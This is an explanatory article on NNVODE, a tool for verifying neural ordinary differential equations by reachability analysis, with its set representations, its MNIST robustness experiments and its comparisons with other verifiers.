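# NNVODE: verifying neural ordinary differential equations by reachability analysis

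## Neural ODEs, reachable sets and the origin of NNVODE

NNVODE is a method and software tool for proving properties of neural ordinary differential equations, or neural ODEs. A neural ODE uses a neural network to give the rate of change of a state, and produces its output by solving the resulting differential equation. Given a set of possible inputs, NNVODE computes a set that must contain every output the model can produce from them. A user can compare that set with a requirement, for example that a car never comes too close to the one ahead, or that small changes to an image never change its label. Diego Manzanas Lopez, Patrick Musau, Nathaniel Hamilton and Taylor Johnson of Vanderbilt University introduced the tool in 2022 as an extension of NNV, a MATLAB toolbox for neural network verification. Their research group, VeriVITAL, has since merged it into NNV.

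### The equation and its solution

A conventional neural network passes its input through a fixed sequence of layers. A fully connected layer multiplies its input x by a matrix of weights W, adds a vector of constants b, and applies an activation function σ to the result: h(x) = σ(Wx + b). In 2018 Chen, Rubanova, Bettencourt and Duvenaud proposed a different design. Instead of specifying the layers that turn one hidden state into the next, they used a network g to give the direction and speed in which the state changes:

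dz/dt = g(z), z(0) = z₀

Here z is the state, a list of numbers, and its starting value z₀ is the input. A numerical solver starts at z₀, evaluates g there, moves the state a short way in the direction given by g, and repeats this until an end time T. The state z(T) is the output. Neural ODEs attracted interest because they save memory and can handle data recorded at irregular intervals.

In *Reachability Analysis of a General Class of Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*, Manzanas Lopez, Musau and colleagues (2022) give a small example with a state of two numbers. Their g has five neurons with the S-shaped activation tanh, followed by two linear neurons, so that dz/dt = W₂ tanh(W₁z + b₁) + b₂. The two matrices and two vectors contain 27 numbers. Once training has fixed them, they determine which way the state moves from every point of the plane.

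The equation must have exactly one solution from each starting state for the output to be well defined. NNVODE therefore assumes that g is Lipschitz continuous, meaning that some constant L satisfies ‖g(a) − g(b)‖ ≤ L‖a − b‖ for all states a and b. Nearby states then have similar rates of change, and the Picard–Lindelöf theorem guarantees a unique solution. Without such a bound, solutions can branch. For example, the right-hand side of dz/dt = 2√|z| becomes infinitely steep at zero, and from z(0) = 0 the state may either stay at 0 or follow z = t². Networks of tanh or sigmoid neurons always meet the condition because each layer can stretch distances only by a limited factor. NNVODE also allows exponential activations, which meet it only within bounded regions. Solutions are then still unique, but they may go to infinity in finite time.

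### End states and whole trajectories

Neural ODEs have two uses, which require different reachable sets. A neural ODE can be part of a larger network, where it replaces a run of similar layers and makes the model smaller. The end time T is then part of the model, fixed before training and typically equal to 1. The states before T don't matter because the next layer receives only z(T). A neural ODE can also model a process in time, such as the motion of a vehicle. The user then chooses T, and the states at all times up to T matter, because a car that is at a safe distance after five seconds may still have hit something after three.

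Verification replaces the single input with a set R₀ of inputs. The reachable set is the set of all states or outputs that the model can produce from R₀. If ζ(t; z₀) stands for the state at time t of the solution that starts at z₀, the reachable set at the end time is

R(T) = { ζ(T; z₀) : z₀ ∈ R₀ }

and the reachable set for the whole period, R([0, T]), is the union of the sets R(t) over all t from 0 to T. The formula that Manzanas Lopez and colleagues print for the end-time set lets t range over the whole interval, which would make the two sets identical. This is a slip, since their text and their algorithm keep them apart.

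A requirement can hold for the end state but fail for the whole trajectory. For example, a network with the single weight −1 gives the equation dz/dt = −z, whose solutions are z₀e^(−t). If the inputs range from 1 to 2, the states at T = 1 range from about 0.37 to 0.74, while the states over the whole period range from about 0.37 to 2. The requirement that z be below 1 therefore holds at T = 1 but not throughout the trajectory.

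### General neural ODEs

Many models combine neural ODEs with conventional layers. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues define a general neural ODE (GNODE) as any chain of N layers in which at least one is an ODE block, meaning a neural ODE used as a layer. Any other layers are ordinary ones, such as fully connected or convolutional layers. The ODE blocks can appear anywhere in the chain. A plain neural ODE is a GNODE whose only layer is an ODE block.

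The definition also takes in variants that other researchers devised to get round a weakness of the original design. Because solutions are unique, two trajectories can never meet. A neural ODE whose state is one number therefore cannot learn to send 1 to −1 and −1 to 1, since the two solutions would have to pass through each other. A chain of three layers can do it:

1. An ordinary layer turns the input x into the pair (x, 0).
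2. An ODE block moves the pair for one unit of time according to dz₁/dt = z₂ and dz₂/dt = −π²z₁.
3. An ordinary layer outputs z₁ and drops z₂.

The solution is z₁(t) = x cos(πt), so the output is −x. Halfway through, both trajectories have z₁ = 0, but their values of z₂ differ and the pairs never collide. The extra number makes this an augmented neural ODE. It is also a second-order neural ODE, because z₂ is the velocity of z₁ and the block in effect specifies an acceleration. In a trained model, a network replaces the hand-picked equations. An augmented model learns both rates of change, while a second-order model keeps dz₁/dt = z₂ and learns only the acceleration. The damped-oscillator models in the 2022 paper have the same three-part structure, with zero, one or two extra dimensions. The paper's cruise-control models are third-order, so the network learns how the accelerations of two cars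 change, and speeds and positions follow from the accelerations.

The reachable set of a chain can be computed layer by layer. If fₖ is the function that layer k computes, then Rₖ = { fₖ(y) : y ∈ Rₖ₋₁ }, and the set after the last layer is the reachable set of the model. At each layer, NNVODE takes the set from the previous layer, checks whether the current layer is an ordinary layer or an ODE block, and calls the matching method.

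### Soundness, completeness and robustness

For most nonlinear equations nobody can compute the reachable set exactly. NNVODE computes an over-approximation, a set that contains the whole reachable set and possibly more. For a model F, an input set R₀ and a computed set S, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues define two properties:

- S is sound if F(x) lies in S for every x in R₀. No reachable output is missing.
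- S is complete if, in addition, every y in S equals F(x) for some x in R₀. Nothing in S is superfluous.

A complete set in this sense is the exact reachable set. The NNVODE paper describes its approach as sound and incomplete, so the method cannot always determine whether a requirement holds. In the decay example, the computed interval from 0.3 to 0.8 is a sound over-approximation of the true end states, 0.37 to 0.74. If z(1) must stay below 0.9, the whole computed interval meets the requirement, so all true end states do too, and the answer is "safe". If the limit is 0.75, the true end states still meet it, but the computed interval extends beyond it. The user cannot tell whether any true end state does too, so the answer is "not proved". A limit of 0.7 gives the same answer, although some inputs do violate it.

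*NNV 2.0* (Manzanas Lopez, Choi and colleagues, 2023) makes the same distinction within the wider toolbox. Its exact methods can always determine whether a property holds, given enough time, while its over-approximate methods may return "unknown". The code example on the home page of VeriVITAL's *NNV* therefore returns 1 for safe, 0 for unsafe and 2 for unknown. Showing that a model is unsafe normally takes an actual input that breaks the requirement.

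Testing can find such an input but cannot show that none exists, because R₀ usually holds infinitely many points and a failure may lie between the ones tested. Even the extreme cases are too many to try. If each of the 784 pixels of a small greyscale image may go up or down by a fixed amount, there are 2⁷⁸⁴ combinations, or about 10²³⁶. When the model describes a process in time, a test can also miss a failure that occurs between the moments at which the solver records the state.

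Two tools in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) illustrate the difference. Sarthak Das's SobolBox samples inputs, searches for the most extreme outputs, and reports that no violation exists if the output range it finds meets the requirement. The true range may be wider, so the competition report classes these verdicts as "high-confidence but unsound". Konstantin Kaulen's SuperSimple computes limits that the outputs cannot exceed. It reports that no violation exists only if those limits prove it, and otherwise returns "unknown". NNVODE, like SuperSimple, is sound. Sampling is still useful alongside a sound method. NNV's entry in the competition first ran a fixed number of simulations to look for a counterexample, then used reachability analysis if it found none.

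The usual requirement for classifiers is local robustness. A model is locally robust at an input x, for a distance ε, if it gives the same label to x and to every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε. In the 2022 experiments, the distance between two images is the largest difference in any single pixel, so the input set is a box around the original image. The model is robust at that image if the original label has the highest score at every point of the reachable set. A proof of robustness applies only to the images in that box, and it does not establish that the label is correct.

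### Earlier work and the claim of priority

Several groups had studied the reliability of neural ODEs before 2022. Carrara and colleagues in 2019 and Yan and colleagues in 2020 tested neural ODE classifiers on perturbed images and found them more robust than conventional networks, but these tests covered only the images tried. Gruenbacher, Hasani and colleagues (2020) computed reachable sets in *On The Verification of Neural ODEs with Stochastic Guarantees*, and several of them later built the tool GoTube on the same idea. Their computed sets contain the true states only with a stated probability, and the method applies to purely continuous models, without ordinary layers.

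Existing deterministic tools each covered part of the problem. Flow\*, CORA and JuliaReach, which analyse differential equations in general, could analyse a single neural ODE after small adaptations. Verifiers for conventional networks, such as Marabou, could not handle differential equations. Tools for control systems could handle a network combined with a differential equation, but only when the network controlled the system that the equation described.

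Manzanas Lopez and colleagues present NNVODE as, to the best of their knowledge, "the first deterministic verification framework for a general class of neural ODEs". The claim needs both qualifiers, because "deterministic" excludes the work of Gruenbacher and colleagues and "general class" excludes the tools that handle one equation at a time. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues also concede that JuliaReach, or the control-system verifier Verisig, might, with minor modifications, handle chains whose ordinary layers are all fully connected and have smooth activations.

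Zeqiri and colleagues presented a rival method, GAINS, within months of NNVODE, at a NeurIPS workshop at the end of 2022 (*Efficient Robustness Verification of Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*). GAINS uses solvers that take variable but discrete time steps, represents their possible trajectories as a graph, and propagates bounds along it. It therefore analyses the model as this kind of solver computes it, whereas NNVODE's definitions refer to the exact solution of the equation. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues list GAINS as related work in 2023 and repeat their claim to be first, which the dates support.

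### From workshop paper to NNV 3.0

The four authors presented a first version, *Verification of Neural Ordinary Differential Equations using Reachability Analysis*, as a poster at a formal verification workshop at ICML 2022, a large machine learning conference. They released an extended version of the main paper on 13 July 2022, and the main paper appeared that September in Warsaw at FORMATS, a conference on the analysis of timed systems. On 20 July Vanderbilt issued the doctoral dissertation of Manzanas Lopez (2022), *Learning and Verification of Dynamical Systems with Neural Network Components*, which includes the framework and work on autonomous vehicles with neural network controllers. Johnson was the adviser, and Radu Grosu, a co-author of the stochastic methods, sat on the committee.

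NNVODE soon became part of NNV. According to the version history in VeriVITAL's *NNV 3.0 Summary*, the first NNV, published at the verification conference CAV in 2020, handled feedforward and convolutional networks and control systems. It used star sets, a way of describing flat-sided regions in many dimensions. NNV 2.0, published at CAV in 2023, added neural ODEs, recurrent networks and networks that label every pixel of an image. It also brought these models under a common software class.

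NNV 3.0 followed in 2026 and added graph networks, video and fairness properties. *NNV3* (2026) lists neural ODEs among the features kept from version 2.0. VeriVITAL's version history gives the paper's venue as FM 2026, but the accompanying software release is tagged for another conference, ATVA. The group has also begun a Python successor, n2v. Its description in the 2026 competition report mentions star sets and zonotopes but not neural ODEs.

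The ODE block is one of 48 layer types in the current NNV toolbox. VeriVITAL's *Supported Architectures & Layers* compares NNV with 13 other verifiers and lists only one of them, StarV, as supporting neural ODEs. The comparison omits GoTube and GAINS, so it understates the number of verifiers that handle neural ODEs.

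## Star sets: ordinary layers, linear ODE blocks and image classifiers

NNVODE has to represent an infinite set of states finitely and carry it through each layer. It uses star sets for ordinary layers and for ODE blocks without nonlinear activations. Linear operations introduce no error into a star set, so all the over-approximation in NNVODE's image classifiers comes from the activation functions of the ordinary layers.

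### Star sets and affine layers

A star set consists of a centre p, direction vectors v₁, …, vₘ and a list of linear inequalities. Bak and Duggirala (2017), in *Simulation-Equivalent Reachability of Large Linear Systems with Inputs*, define it as the set of all points

x = p + α₁v₁ + … + αₘvₘ

whose weights α satisfy Cα ≤ d, where the matrix C and the vector d hold the inequalities. Any region bounded by linear inequalities fits this form. The centre is then the origin, the vectors point along the coordinate axes, and the region's own inequalities limit the weights. A zonotope is a star set whose weights each range independently from −1 to 1. Zonotopes are always symmetric about their centre, so a star set can represent a triangle and a zonotope cannot.

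When each pixel of an image may change by up to ε, the centre of the star set is the original image. Each changeable pixel has one direction vector, an image that is 1 at that pixel and 0 elsewhere, and the vector's weight ranges from −ε to ε.

An affine layer multiplies its input by a matrix W and adds a vector b. Applied to a point of the star set, it gives

W(p + α₁v₁ + … + αₘvₘ) + b = (Wp + b) + α₁Wv₁ + … + αₘWvₘ

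The result is another star set, with centre Wp + b, vectors Wvᵢ and the same inequalities. It contains exactly the reachable outputs. *Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars* (Tran, Bak and colleagues, 2020) proves the same for convolution, average pooling and batch normalization, which are also affine. An affine layer applies its weights to the centre and the vectors, but adds its constants only to the centre. If all 784 pixels of a small image can change, it takes 785 ordinary evaluations, one for the centre and one for each vector.

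### Enclosing a ReLU

The most common activation in these classifiers is the ReLU, y = max(0, x), which replaces negative inputs with zero. If a neuron's input is positive throughout the star set, the ReLU leaves it unchanged, and if the input is negative throughout, the output is zero. In both cases the ReLU acts as an affine map, so the resulting star set is exact. The difficulty arises when the input can have either sign, because the ReLU is then not affine over the whole set.

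When a ReLU neuron's input x can be either negative or positive, NNV's exact method splits the star set in two. One part adds the constraint x ≤ 0 and sets that neuron's coordinate to zero, while the other adds x ≥ 0 and is otherwise unchanged. Splitting introduces no approximation error, but k such neurons can produce up to 2ᵏ star sets.

The approximate method keeps a single star set. It adds a new weight y for the neuron's output and limits it with inequalities. If the input ranges from l to u, with l below zero and u above it, the limits are

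y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l)

Together they describe a triangle that contains the graph of the ReLU. For inputs from −1 to 3, the upper limit is y ≤ 0.75(x + 1). This line meets the graph at both ends. At x = 0 the true output is 0, but the triangle allows every output from 0 to 0.75.

Max pooling, which keeps the largest value in a small patch of the image, works similarly. In an example by Tran and colleagues, a patch has two candidates for the maximum, 4 + α and 3, with α between −2 and 2. The exact method splits the star set at α = −1, where the two values are equal. The approximate method adds a weight β with β ≥ 4 + α, β ≥ 3 and β ≤ 6.

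NNV needs the input range of each neuron to draw the triangle. Finding an exact range requires solving linear programs, which maximize or minimize a linear quantity under linear inequalities. Tran and colleagues estimate that this would take about ten hours for an array of 224 × 224 × 32 values, at 0.01 seconds per program. NNV therefore makes a quick, rough estimate of each range first and skips the linear programs for neurons whose estimated range rules out a change of sign. Its "relaxed" methods also use rough ranges for a chosen percentage of the remaining neurons.

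Manzanas Lopez and colleagues compared these options in 2023 on 90 properties of ACAS Xu, a set of networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. The exact method settled all 90 properties. The approximate method settled 67, but took 0.64 seconds instead of 522 on one group of properties and 0.65 seconds instead of 90 on the other. Relaxing a quarter of the programs reduced the number settled to 20 and saved almost no time.

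For a classifier, the final step uses linear programs to check whether another label scores at least as high as the original label anywhere in the output star set. If one does, the approximate method returns "unknown", according to VeriVITAL's NNV documentation (*Star Set Reachability*). The NNVODE classifier experiments used this method for all ordinary layers.

### Linear ODE blocks

An ODE block becomes much simpler if its network g has no nonlinear activations. With two layers,

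dz/dt = W₂(W₁z + b₁) + b₂ = W₂W₁z + (W₂b₁ + b₂)

This has the form dz/dt = Az + c, with A = W₂W₁ and c = W₂b₁ + b₂. More layers collapse in the same way. The equation has a known solution:

z(T) = e^(AT)z₀ + k, where k = ∫₀ᵀ e^(A(T−s))c ds

The matrix exponential e^(AT) is the sum I + AT + (AT)²/2! + (AT)³/3! + …, where I is the identity matrix. It extends the ordinary exponential to many variables. In one variable, dz/dt = −z has the solution e^(−T)z₀ at time T. The vector k is the contribution of the constant term c and does not depend on the starting state. *TNODEV* (Sayed, Meyer and Ghazel, 2026), a paper on a rival verifier, shows that e^(AT) and k both come from the exponential of a single matrix. That matrix is A with c added as an extra column and a row of zeros added below, all multiplied by T. The top rows of its exponential contain e^(AT) and k.

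For a fixed T, the block is therefore one affine map, so the image of a star set can be computed exactly, as for a fully connected layer. The centre p becomes e^(AT)p + k, each vector vᵢ becomes e^(AT)vᵢ, and the inequalities stay the same.

NNVODE calls this its "direct" method and takes it from Bak and Duggirala. Their version does not need the matrix exponential. For a system with n variables, it runs n + 1 simulations, one starting at the origin and one starting a unit step along each axis. Because the equation is linear, combinations of these runs give the state reached from any other starting point. Their tool Hylaa verified a model with 10,914 variables in about six hours and 23 minutes.

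Bak and Duggirala's reachable set contains only the states that simulations record at multiples of a fixed time step, so their guarantee does not cover the moments between steps. Their companion report, *Direct Verification of Linear Systems with over 10000 Dimensions* (2017), gives an example of a violation this can miss. One variable in a building model must stay below 0.004. With a step of 0.1 the method declared the model safe, but with a step of 0.01 it found a violation at time 0.07. They also describe a way to make the results hold at all times, which is to bound all states during the first step with some other method and start from that larger set.

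This gap matters for linear models of processes over time, but not for the classifiers, which use only z(T). Manzanas Lopez and colleagues say the direct method has soundness guarantees, but for a whole trajectory, Bak and Duggirala's algorithm is guaranteed to be sound only at the time steps. The method is also "exact" only if rounding is ignored. When Bak and Duggirala replayed their counterexamples in high-accuracy simulations, the end points differed by at most about 0.00002.

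### Why the shape of the set matters

Consider an ODE block with dz₁/dt = −z₂ and dz₂/dt = z₁, which rotates the state around the origin at constant speed. At T = π/4 it has turned every point by 45 degrees, and

e^(AT) ≈ [0.707 −0.707; 0.707 0.707]

where the semicolon separates the two rows. Let the input set be the box [0.9, 1.1] × [−0.1, 0.1]. As a star set, it has centre (1, 0), vectors (0.1, 0) and (0, 0.1), and weights from −1 to 1. After the turn, the centre is about (0.707, 0.707) and the vectors are about (0.071, 0.071) and (−0.071, 0.071). The set is now a square standing on one corner, and its area is still 0.04.

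A tool that stores only boxes has to enclose this tilted square in an upright one. Each side of the enclosing box is 0.2 × √2 ≈ 0.283 long, so its area is 0.08. The box gives the correct range for each coordinate but loses the link between the coordinates. It includes a point where z₁ and z₂ both take their largest values, which the true set does not contain.

If the tool repeats this step, each further turn of 45 degrees multiplies the box's width by √2 again, because the tool treats the false corners as real states and draws a new box around them. Eight turns make a full circle, so the true set is back at [0.9, 1.1] × [−0.1, 0.1]. The computed box is [−0.6, 2.6] × [−1.6, 1.6], which is 16 times as wide and has 256 times the area. It contains the origin, although every true state stays at least 0.9 away from it. This growth is called the wrapping effect. A star set avoids it here because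 its vectors turn with the states.

### The MNIST experiments

Manzanas Lopez and colleagues tested the method on six classifiers for MNIST, a dataset of 28 × 28 pixel greyscale images of handwritten digits. In three of them, called FNODE, all the ordinary layers are fully connected. The other three, called CNODE, begin with two convolutional layers, each followed by batch normalization and a ReLU. Each model has one ODE block followed by an output layer for the ten digits. The output layer ends in a softmax, which turns scores into probabilities without changing their order.

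For each attack, NNVODE drew 50 random images and tried to prove local robustness at each. The perturbations of 0.5, 1 and 2 are on a pixel scale of 0 to 255, so they amount to about 0.2%, 0.4% and 0.8% of the full range. (The paper's text has 0.05 for the smallest, but its table and later repeats of the test have 0.5.) Ordinary image files store whole grey levels, so a change of 0.5 doesn't reach the next level, but the proof still covers all the fractional values in between.

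The table gives the share of images proved robust when every pixel may change, with the average time per image.

| Model | States in ODE block | Accuracy | ±0.5 | ±1 | ±2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FNODE_S | 10 | 96.95% | 100%, 0.08 s | 98%, 0.11 s | 98%, 0.12 s |
| FNODE_M | 16 | 97.72% | 100%, 0.09 s | 100%, 0.12 s | 98%, 0.21 s |
| FNODE_L | 16 | 97.57% | 100%, 0.11 s | 100%, 0.17 s | 96%, 0.50 s |
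| CNODE_S | 676 | 97.06% | 98%, 14.0 s | 96%, 15.8 s | 86%, 17.6 s |
| CNODE_M | 1,690 | 98.11% | 100%, 176.5 s | 100%, 193.8 s | 100%, 293.8 s |
| CNODE_L | 2,704 | 96.02% | 100%, 1,064 s | 100%, 1,089 s | 100%, 1,736 s |

A second set of attacks changed only 80 pixels, but by larger amounts: 1%, 5% and 10% of the full range.

| Model | ±2.55 | ±12.75 | ±25.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FNODE_S | 100%, 0.02 s | 98%, 0.02 s | 98%, 0.03 s |
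| FNODE_M | 100%, 0.02 s | 100%, 0.02 s | 98%, 0.04 s |
| FNODE_L | 100%, 0.02 s | 100%, 0.03 s | 96%, 0.07 s |
| CNODE_S | 98%, 1.9 s | 94%, 3.1 s | 78%, 4.5 s |
| CNODE_M | 100%, 21.5 s | 100%, 83.3 s | 100%, 182.0 s |
| CNODE_L | 100%, 234.6 s | 100%, 522.7 s | 100%, 779.3 s |

The proof rates are high, with only CNODE_S below 90%. An image may go unproved because it has a real counterexample or because the triangles around the ReLUs are too loose, and the published rates don't distinguish between these causes. The samples are also small, so even 50 successes out of 50 are compatible with a true rate of about 94%.

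The main drawback is computation time. At the largest full-image perturbation, verifying CNODE_L takes 29 minutes per image, or about a day for the whole sample. Larger perturbations take longer because more neurons can change sign, and each one adds a weight and new inequalities to the star set. The 80-pixel attacks take less time to verify because the star set starts with 80 direction vectors instead of 784.

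The number of states makes the ODE blocks look more demanding than they are. All six are linear, so these experiments say nothing about nonlinear blocks in image classifiers. In the convolutional models, the network inside the block also has an inner layer of only ten neurons. W₁ therefore has ten rows and W₂ has ten columns, so A = W₂W₁ has rank 10 at most. If u = W₁z + b₁ stands for the ten inner values, then

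du/dt = W₁W₂u + W₁b₂, dz/dt = W₂u + b₂

The ten inner values form a closed system and determine how all 676 to 2,704 states change. However large the state, the block can change it only along the ten columns of W₂ and the fixed direction b₂. The direct method doesn't depend on this simplification, as Hylaa's much larger models show, but the classifiers don't test the method on thousands of independently changing quantities.

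In 2023 Manzanas Lopez and colleagues repeated a small part of the study with NNV 2.0. They allowed every pixel to change by 0.5 in five random images and proved robustness for all five on both CNODE_S and CNODE_M. The average times were 16.3 seconds for CNODE_S and 119.9 seconds for CNODE_M. Five images add little evidence to the original 50, and the times are hard to compare with the earlier ones because they were measured on a different computer.

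### The comparison with TNODEV

A stronger check came from outside Vanderbilt in June 2026, when Sayed and colleagues at Gustave Eiffel University in France ran NNV 2.0 on the first 50 MNIST test images, again with a perturbation of 0.5. It proved 49 images robust on CNODE_S and all 50 on CNODE_M, the same rates as in 2022. They compared NNV 2.0 with their own verifier, TNODEV, which encloses sets in boxes.

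| Model | Method | Images proved | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNODE_S | NNV 2.0 | 49 of 50 | 10.83 s |
| CNODE_S | TNODEV, tight mode | 29 of 50 | 22.97 s |
| CNODE_S | TNODEV, fast mode | 29 of 50 | 2.20 s |
| CNODE_M | NNV 2.0 | 50 of 50 | 166.4 s |
| CNODE_M | TNODEV, tight mode | 30 of 50 | 35.87 s |
| CNODE_M | TNODEV, fast mode | 30 of 50 | 0.83 s |

TNODEV can't yet handle ordinary layers, so both methods use NNV for everything outside the ODE block. Inside the block, NNV propagates the star set exactly. TNODEV replaces the star set with a box at the block's input, applies the matrix exponential, and takes the smallest box containing the result.

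The rotation example shows why this makes so many proofs fail. Boxing the set once kept each coordinate's range but lost the link between the coordinates, so the next rotation added extra width. In the classifiers, the output layer has the same effect. Each score is a weighted sum of all the states in the block, and the box allows them all to take their worst values together. Many of those combinations are impossible, but the verifier has to include them, and another label then appears to win.

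The total width of the box grew about sevenfold through the block in CNODE_S and about eightfold in CNODE_M. Some of this growth may be real, because the block can also stretch the true set. The tight mode uses linear programs to find more accurate ranges at the entrance, but it verified no more images than the fast mode. Sayed and colleagues conclude that the boxes inside the block are the limiting factor. However, both modes discard the links between states at both the entrance and the exit, so the experiment cannot show where more of the loss occurs.

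TNODEV's usual method, which follows a box through time with a numerical solver, did much worse. It verified no images on either model when every pixel could change. When only one pixel could change, it verified individual images in about 26 minutes each. Sayed and colleagues attribute the poor results to the wrapping effect, which is why they switched to the matrix exponential. They also ran TNODEV without refinement, its main strength on other problems, because NNV has no equivalent.

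TNODEV's fast mode was about five times as fast as NNV on the smaller model and 200 times as fast on the larger one. The speed helps only with very small perturbations. At a perturbation of 1, TNODEV proved one image out of 50 on each model. In the 2022 experiments, on different images, NNVODE proved 96% on CNODE_S and 100% on CNODE_M. (Sayed and colleagues quote the CNODE_S result as 49 of 50, but 96% is 48.)

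## Zonotopes: nonlinear ODE blocks and the cost of more dimensions

The exact solution formula used for linear ODE blocks does not apply when a block contains a nonlinear activation such as tanh. For nonlinear blocks, NNVODE calls CORA, a reachability library from the Technical University of Munich, and represents sets of states as zonotopes. The computed sets are over-approximations, and adding state dimensions can make the computation much slower.

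### Linearising in short steps

CORA divides the time from 0 to T into short steps. In each step it approximates g near the centre c of the current set by a linear function:

g(z) = g(c) + J(z − c) + e(z)

The matrix J contains the partial derivatives of g at c, and e(z) is the error of the linear approximation. One step works as follows:

1. CORA leaves out e. The remaining equation is linear, so a matrix exponential moves the zonotope forward.
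2. It computes a box that contains every value of e over the states in this step.
3. It enlarges the zonotope by everything that errors in this box could contribute during the step.
4. It starts the next step from the enlarged zonotope.

The box in step 2 depends on which states the model reaches, and those states depend on the error. CORA therefore starts with a trial bound on the error, computes the set of states reached under that bound, and checks whether the error over that set stays within the bound. If it does not, CORA raises the bound and repeats the computation. For requirements on a whole trajectory, CORA also encloses the states between the start and end of each time step.

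Zonotopes suit this procedure because adding a box to one only appends one vector per state to its list. The list would keep growing with every step, so CORA regularly replaces short vectors with a few that enclose them. This enlarges the set slightly but limits the computation in later steps.

The linearisation error grows faster than the set. Suppose a neuron applies tanh to values centred on 0.5, where the tangent line is 0.462 + 0.786(x − 0.5). For values within a distance r of the centre, Taylor's theorem limits the error to ½Mr², where M is the largest absolute value of the second derivative of tanh in that range. With r = 0.1, M is about 0.76 and the bound is about 0.004. Doubling r to 0.2 raises M only slightly, to about 0.77, but roughly quadruples the bound, to about 0.015.

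The error can therefore compound, because a larger set produces a larger error, which enlarges the set for the next step. Converging trajectories may counteract this growth, but if the true trajectories spread apart, the computed set can become too large to be useful.

Bounding the error takes more computation as the number of states grows. With n states, g has n outputs, each with n² second derivatives, which makes n³ in total, counting duplicates. A model with two states has 8, one with five has 125 and one with twelve has 1,728. CORA has to bound them all over the whole set at every step.

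### Polynomial zonotopes and adaptive settings

A zonotope has flat sides and is symmetric, so it cannot exactly match a set of states that a nonlinear equation has bent. CORA can represent bent sets with polynomial zonotopes. In *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) define a polynomial zonotope as a centre plus two groups of weighted vectors. The vectors in the first group have independent weights, as in an ordinary zonotope. Those in the second are multiplied by powers and products of shared weights, such as α₁² or α₁α₂. All the weights range from −1 to 1.

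For example, the points (α, α²) form an arc of a parabola. A polynomial zonotope represents this arc exactly with one weight and two vectors. Any ordinary zonotope that contains the arc also contains the region between the arc and the straight line joining its ends.

Polynomial zonotopes can represent curves, so CORA can approximate g by a quadratic function instead of a linear one. In the tanh example, this lowers the error bound from 0.004 to about 0.0002 at r = 0.1, and from 0.015 to about 0.002 at r = 0.2. However, each step requires more arithmetic, and bounding the remaining error requires n⁴ third derivatives.

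NNVODE offers both kinds of set, each with fixed or adaptive settings. The user chooses the parameters for fixed settings, such as the time step length. CORA adjusts these parameters during the run if the settings are adaptive, so the user needs no prior knowledge of the model or the method.

### The damped oscillator

Manzanas Lopez and colleagues compared the four combinations on models of a damped oscillator. With zero, one or two extra dimensions, the ODE block has two, three or four states. They limited each computation to two hours. The table gives the times in seconds.

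| Extra dimensions | Zonotope, fixed | Zonotope, adaptive | Polynomial, fixed | Polynomial, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34.0 | 574.5 | 201.7 | 654.0 |
| 1 | 146.4 | 4,205.0 | 1,573.9 | 3,440.9 |
| 2 | 441.0 | over 2 hours | over 2 hours | over 2 hours |

Only the fixed zonotope method finished on all three models. Its running time rose by a factor of 4.3 with the first extra dimension and 3.0 with the second. The number of second derivatives rises somewhat more slowly, by factors of 3.4 and 2.4. The fixed polynomial method took almost eight times as long with the first extra dimension.

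The slower methods gave little extra precision. The adaptive polynomial method gave the smallest sets on the two models that all four methods completed. However, the sets are a few hundredths wide, and the differences between them are visible only when the plots are magnified to a scale of about 0.0001. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues therefore used the fixed zonotope method for all nonlinear blocks in their later experiments.

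The paper is inconsistent about whether the oscillator's ODE block is nonlinear. The main text uses the oscillator to compare methods for nonlinear blocks, but the appendix lists all three layers of the block as linear, in the same notation as for an explicitly linear model. Either the appendix omits the activations, or the test applied nonlinear methods to linear equations. If the equations were linear, the linearisation error would be zero, which would explain why the four sets hardly differ, and the direct method for linear blocks would also have been available. The times would still show how the four procedures slow down with more states, but there would be no reason to expect equally small differences between the sets on a nonlinear block.

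### Comparison with Flow\*, GoTube and JuliaReach

The same paper compares NNVODE with three other tools on single ODE blocks with no ordinary layers. Flow\* and JuliaReach use Taylor models, which express the state as a polynomial in the starting values and time, plus an interval that contains the error. GoTube samples trajectories and builds a tube around them.

The test models are two spirals, an attractor and a cartpole. The spirals have two states and a network with ten inner neurons, which are linear in one version and use tanh in the other. The fixed-point attractor is a continuous-time recurrent network, in which neurons influence one another continuously through weighted connections. Sayed and colleagues give its equation as

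dx/dt = −0.000001x + W tanh(x)

where x contains the activity of five neurons. The five dimensions overstate its complexity. Its matrix W is the product of a 5 × 2 matrix and a 2 × 5 matrix, so apart from the tiny decay term the state can move in only two independent directions.

In the cartpole model, a cart moves along a track to keep a pole upright. Four states describe the cart and pole, and eight more belong to a continuous-time recurrent network that controls the cart. If p stands for the four physical states and h for the eight neurons, then

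dh/dt = −h + tanh(Ah + Bp + b)

and the network pushes the cart with a force of 10 tanh(Ch) newtons, where A, B and C are weight matrices. The other four equations are the ordinary physics of a cart and pole, so a network supplies only part of g.

The table gives the computation times in seconds. The uncertainty is the amount by which each starting value may vary.

| Model | Simulated time | Uncertainty | Flow\* | GoTube | JuliaReach | NNVODE |
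|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear spiral | 10 s | 0.01 | 4.0 | no result | 10.2 | 8.0 |
| Linear spiral | 10 s | 0.05 | 3.7 | no result | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| Linear spiral | 10 s | 0.1 | 3.7 | no result | 7.2 | 7.3 |
| Nonlinear spiral | 10 s | 0.01 | over 2 hours | 106.4 | 58.9 | 47.4 |
| Nonlinear spiral | 10 s | 0.05 | over 2 hours | 106.7 | 41.7 | 46.2 |
| Nonlinear spiral | 10 s | 0.1 | over 2 hours | 106.5 | 41.9 | 46.2 |
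| Attractor | 0.5 s | 0.01 | over 2 hours | 13.6 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| Attractor | 2.5 s | 0.01 | over 2 hours | 42.4 | 5.6 | 6.6 |
| Attractor | 10 s | 0.01 | over 2 hours | 140.2 | 28.4 | 7.5 |
| Cartpole | 0.1 s | 0.0001 | over 2 hours | 183.0 | 3.2 | 67.9 |
| Cartpole | 1 s | 0.0001 | over 2 hours | 1,590.9 | 13.8 | 404.3 |
| Cartpole | 2 s | 0.0001 | over 2 hours | 3,065.7 | 35.5 | 834.7 |
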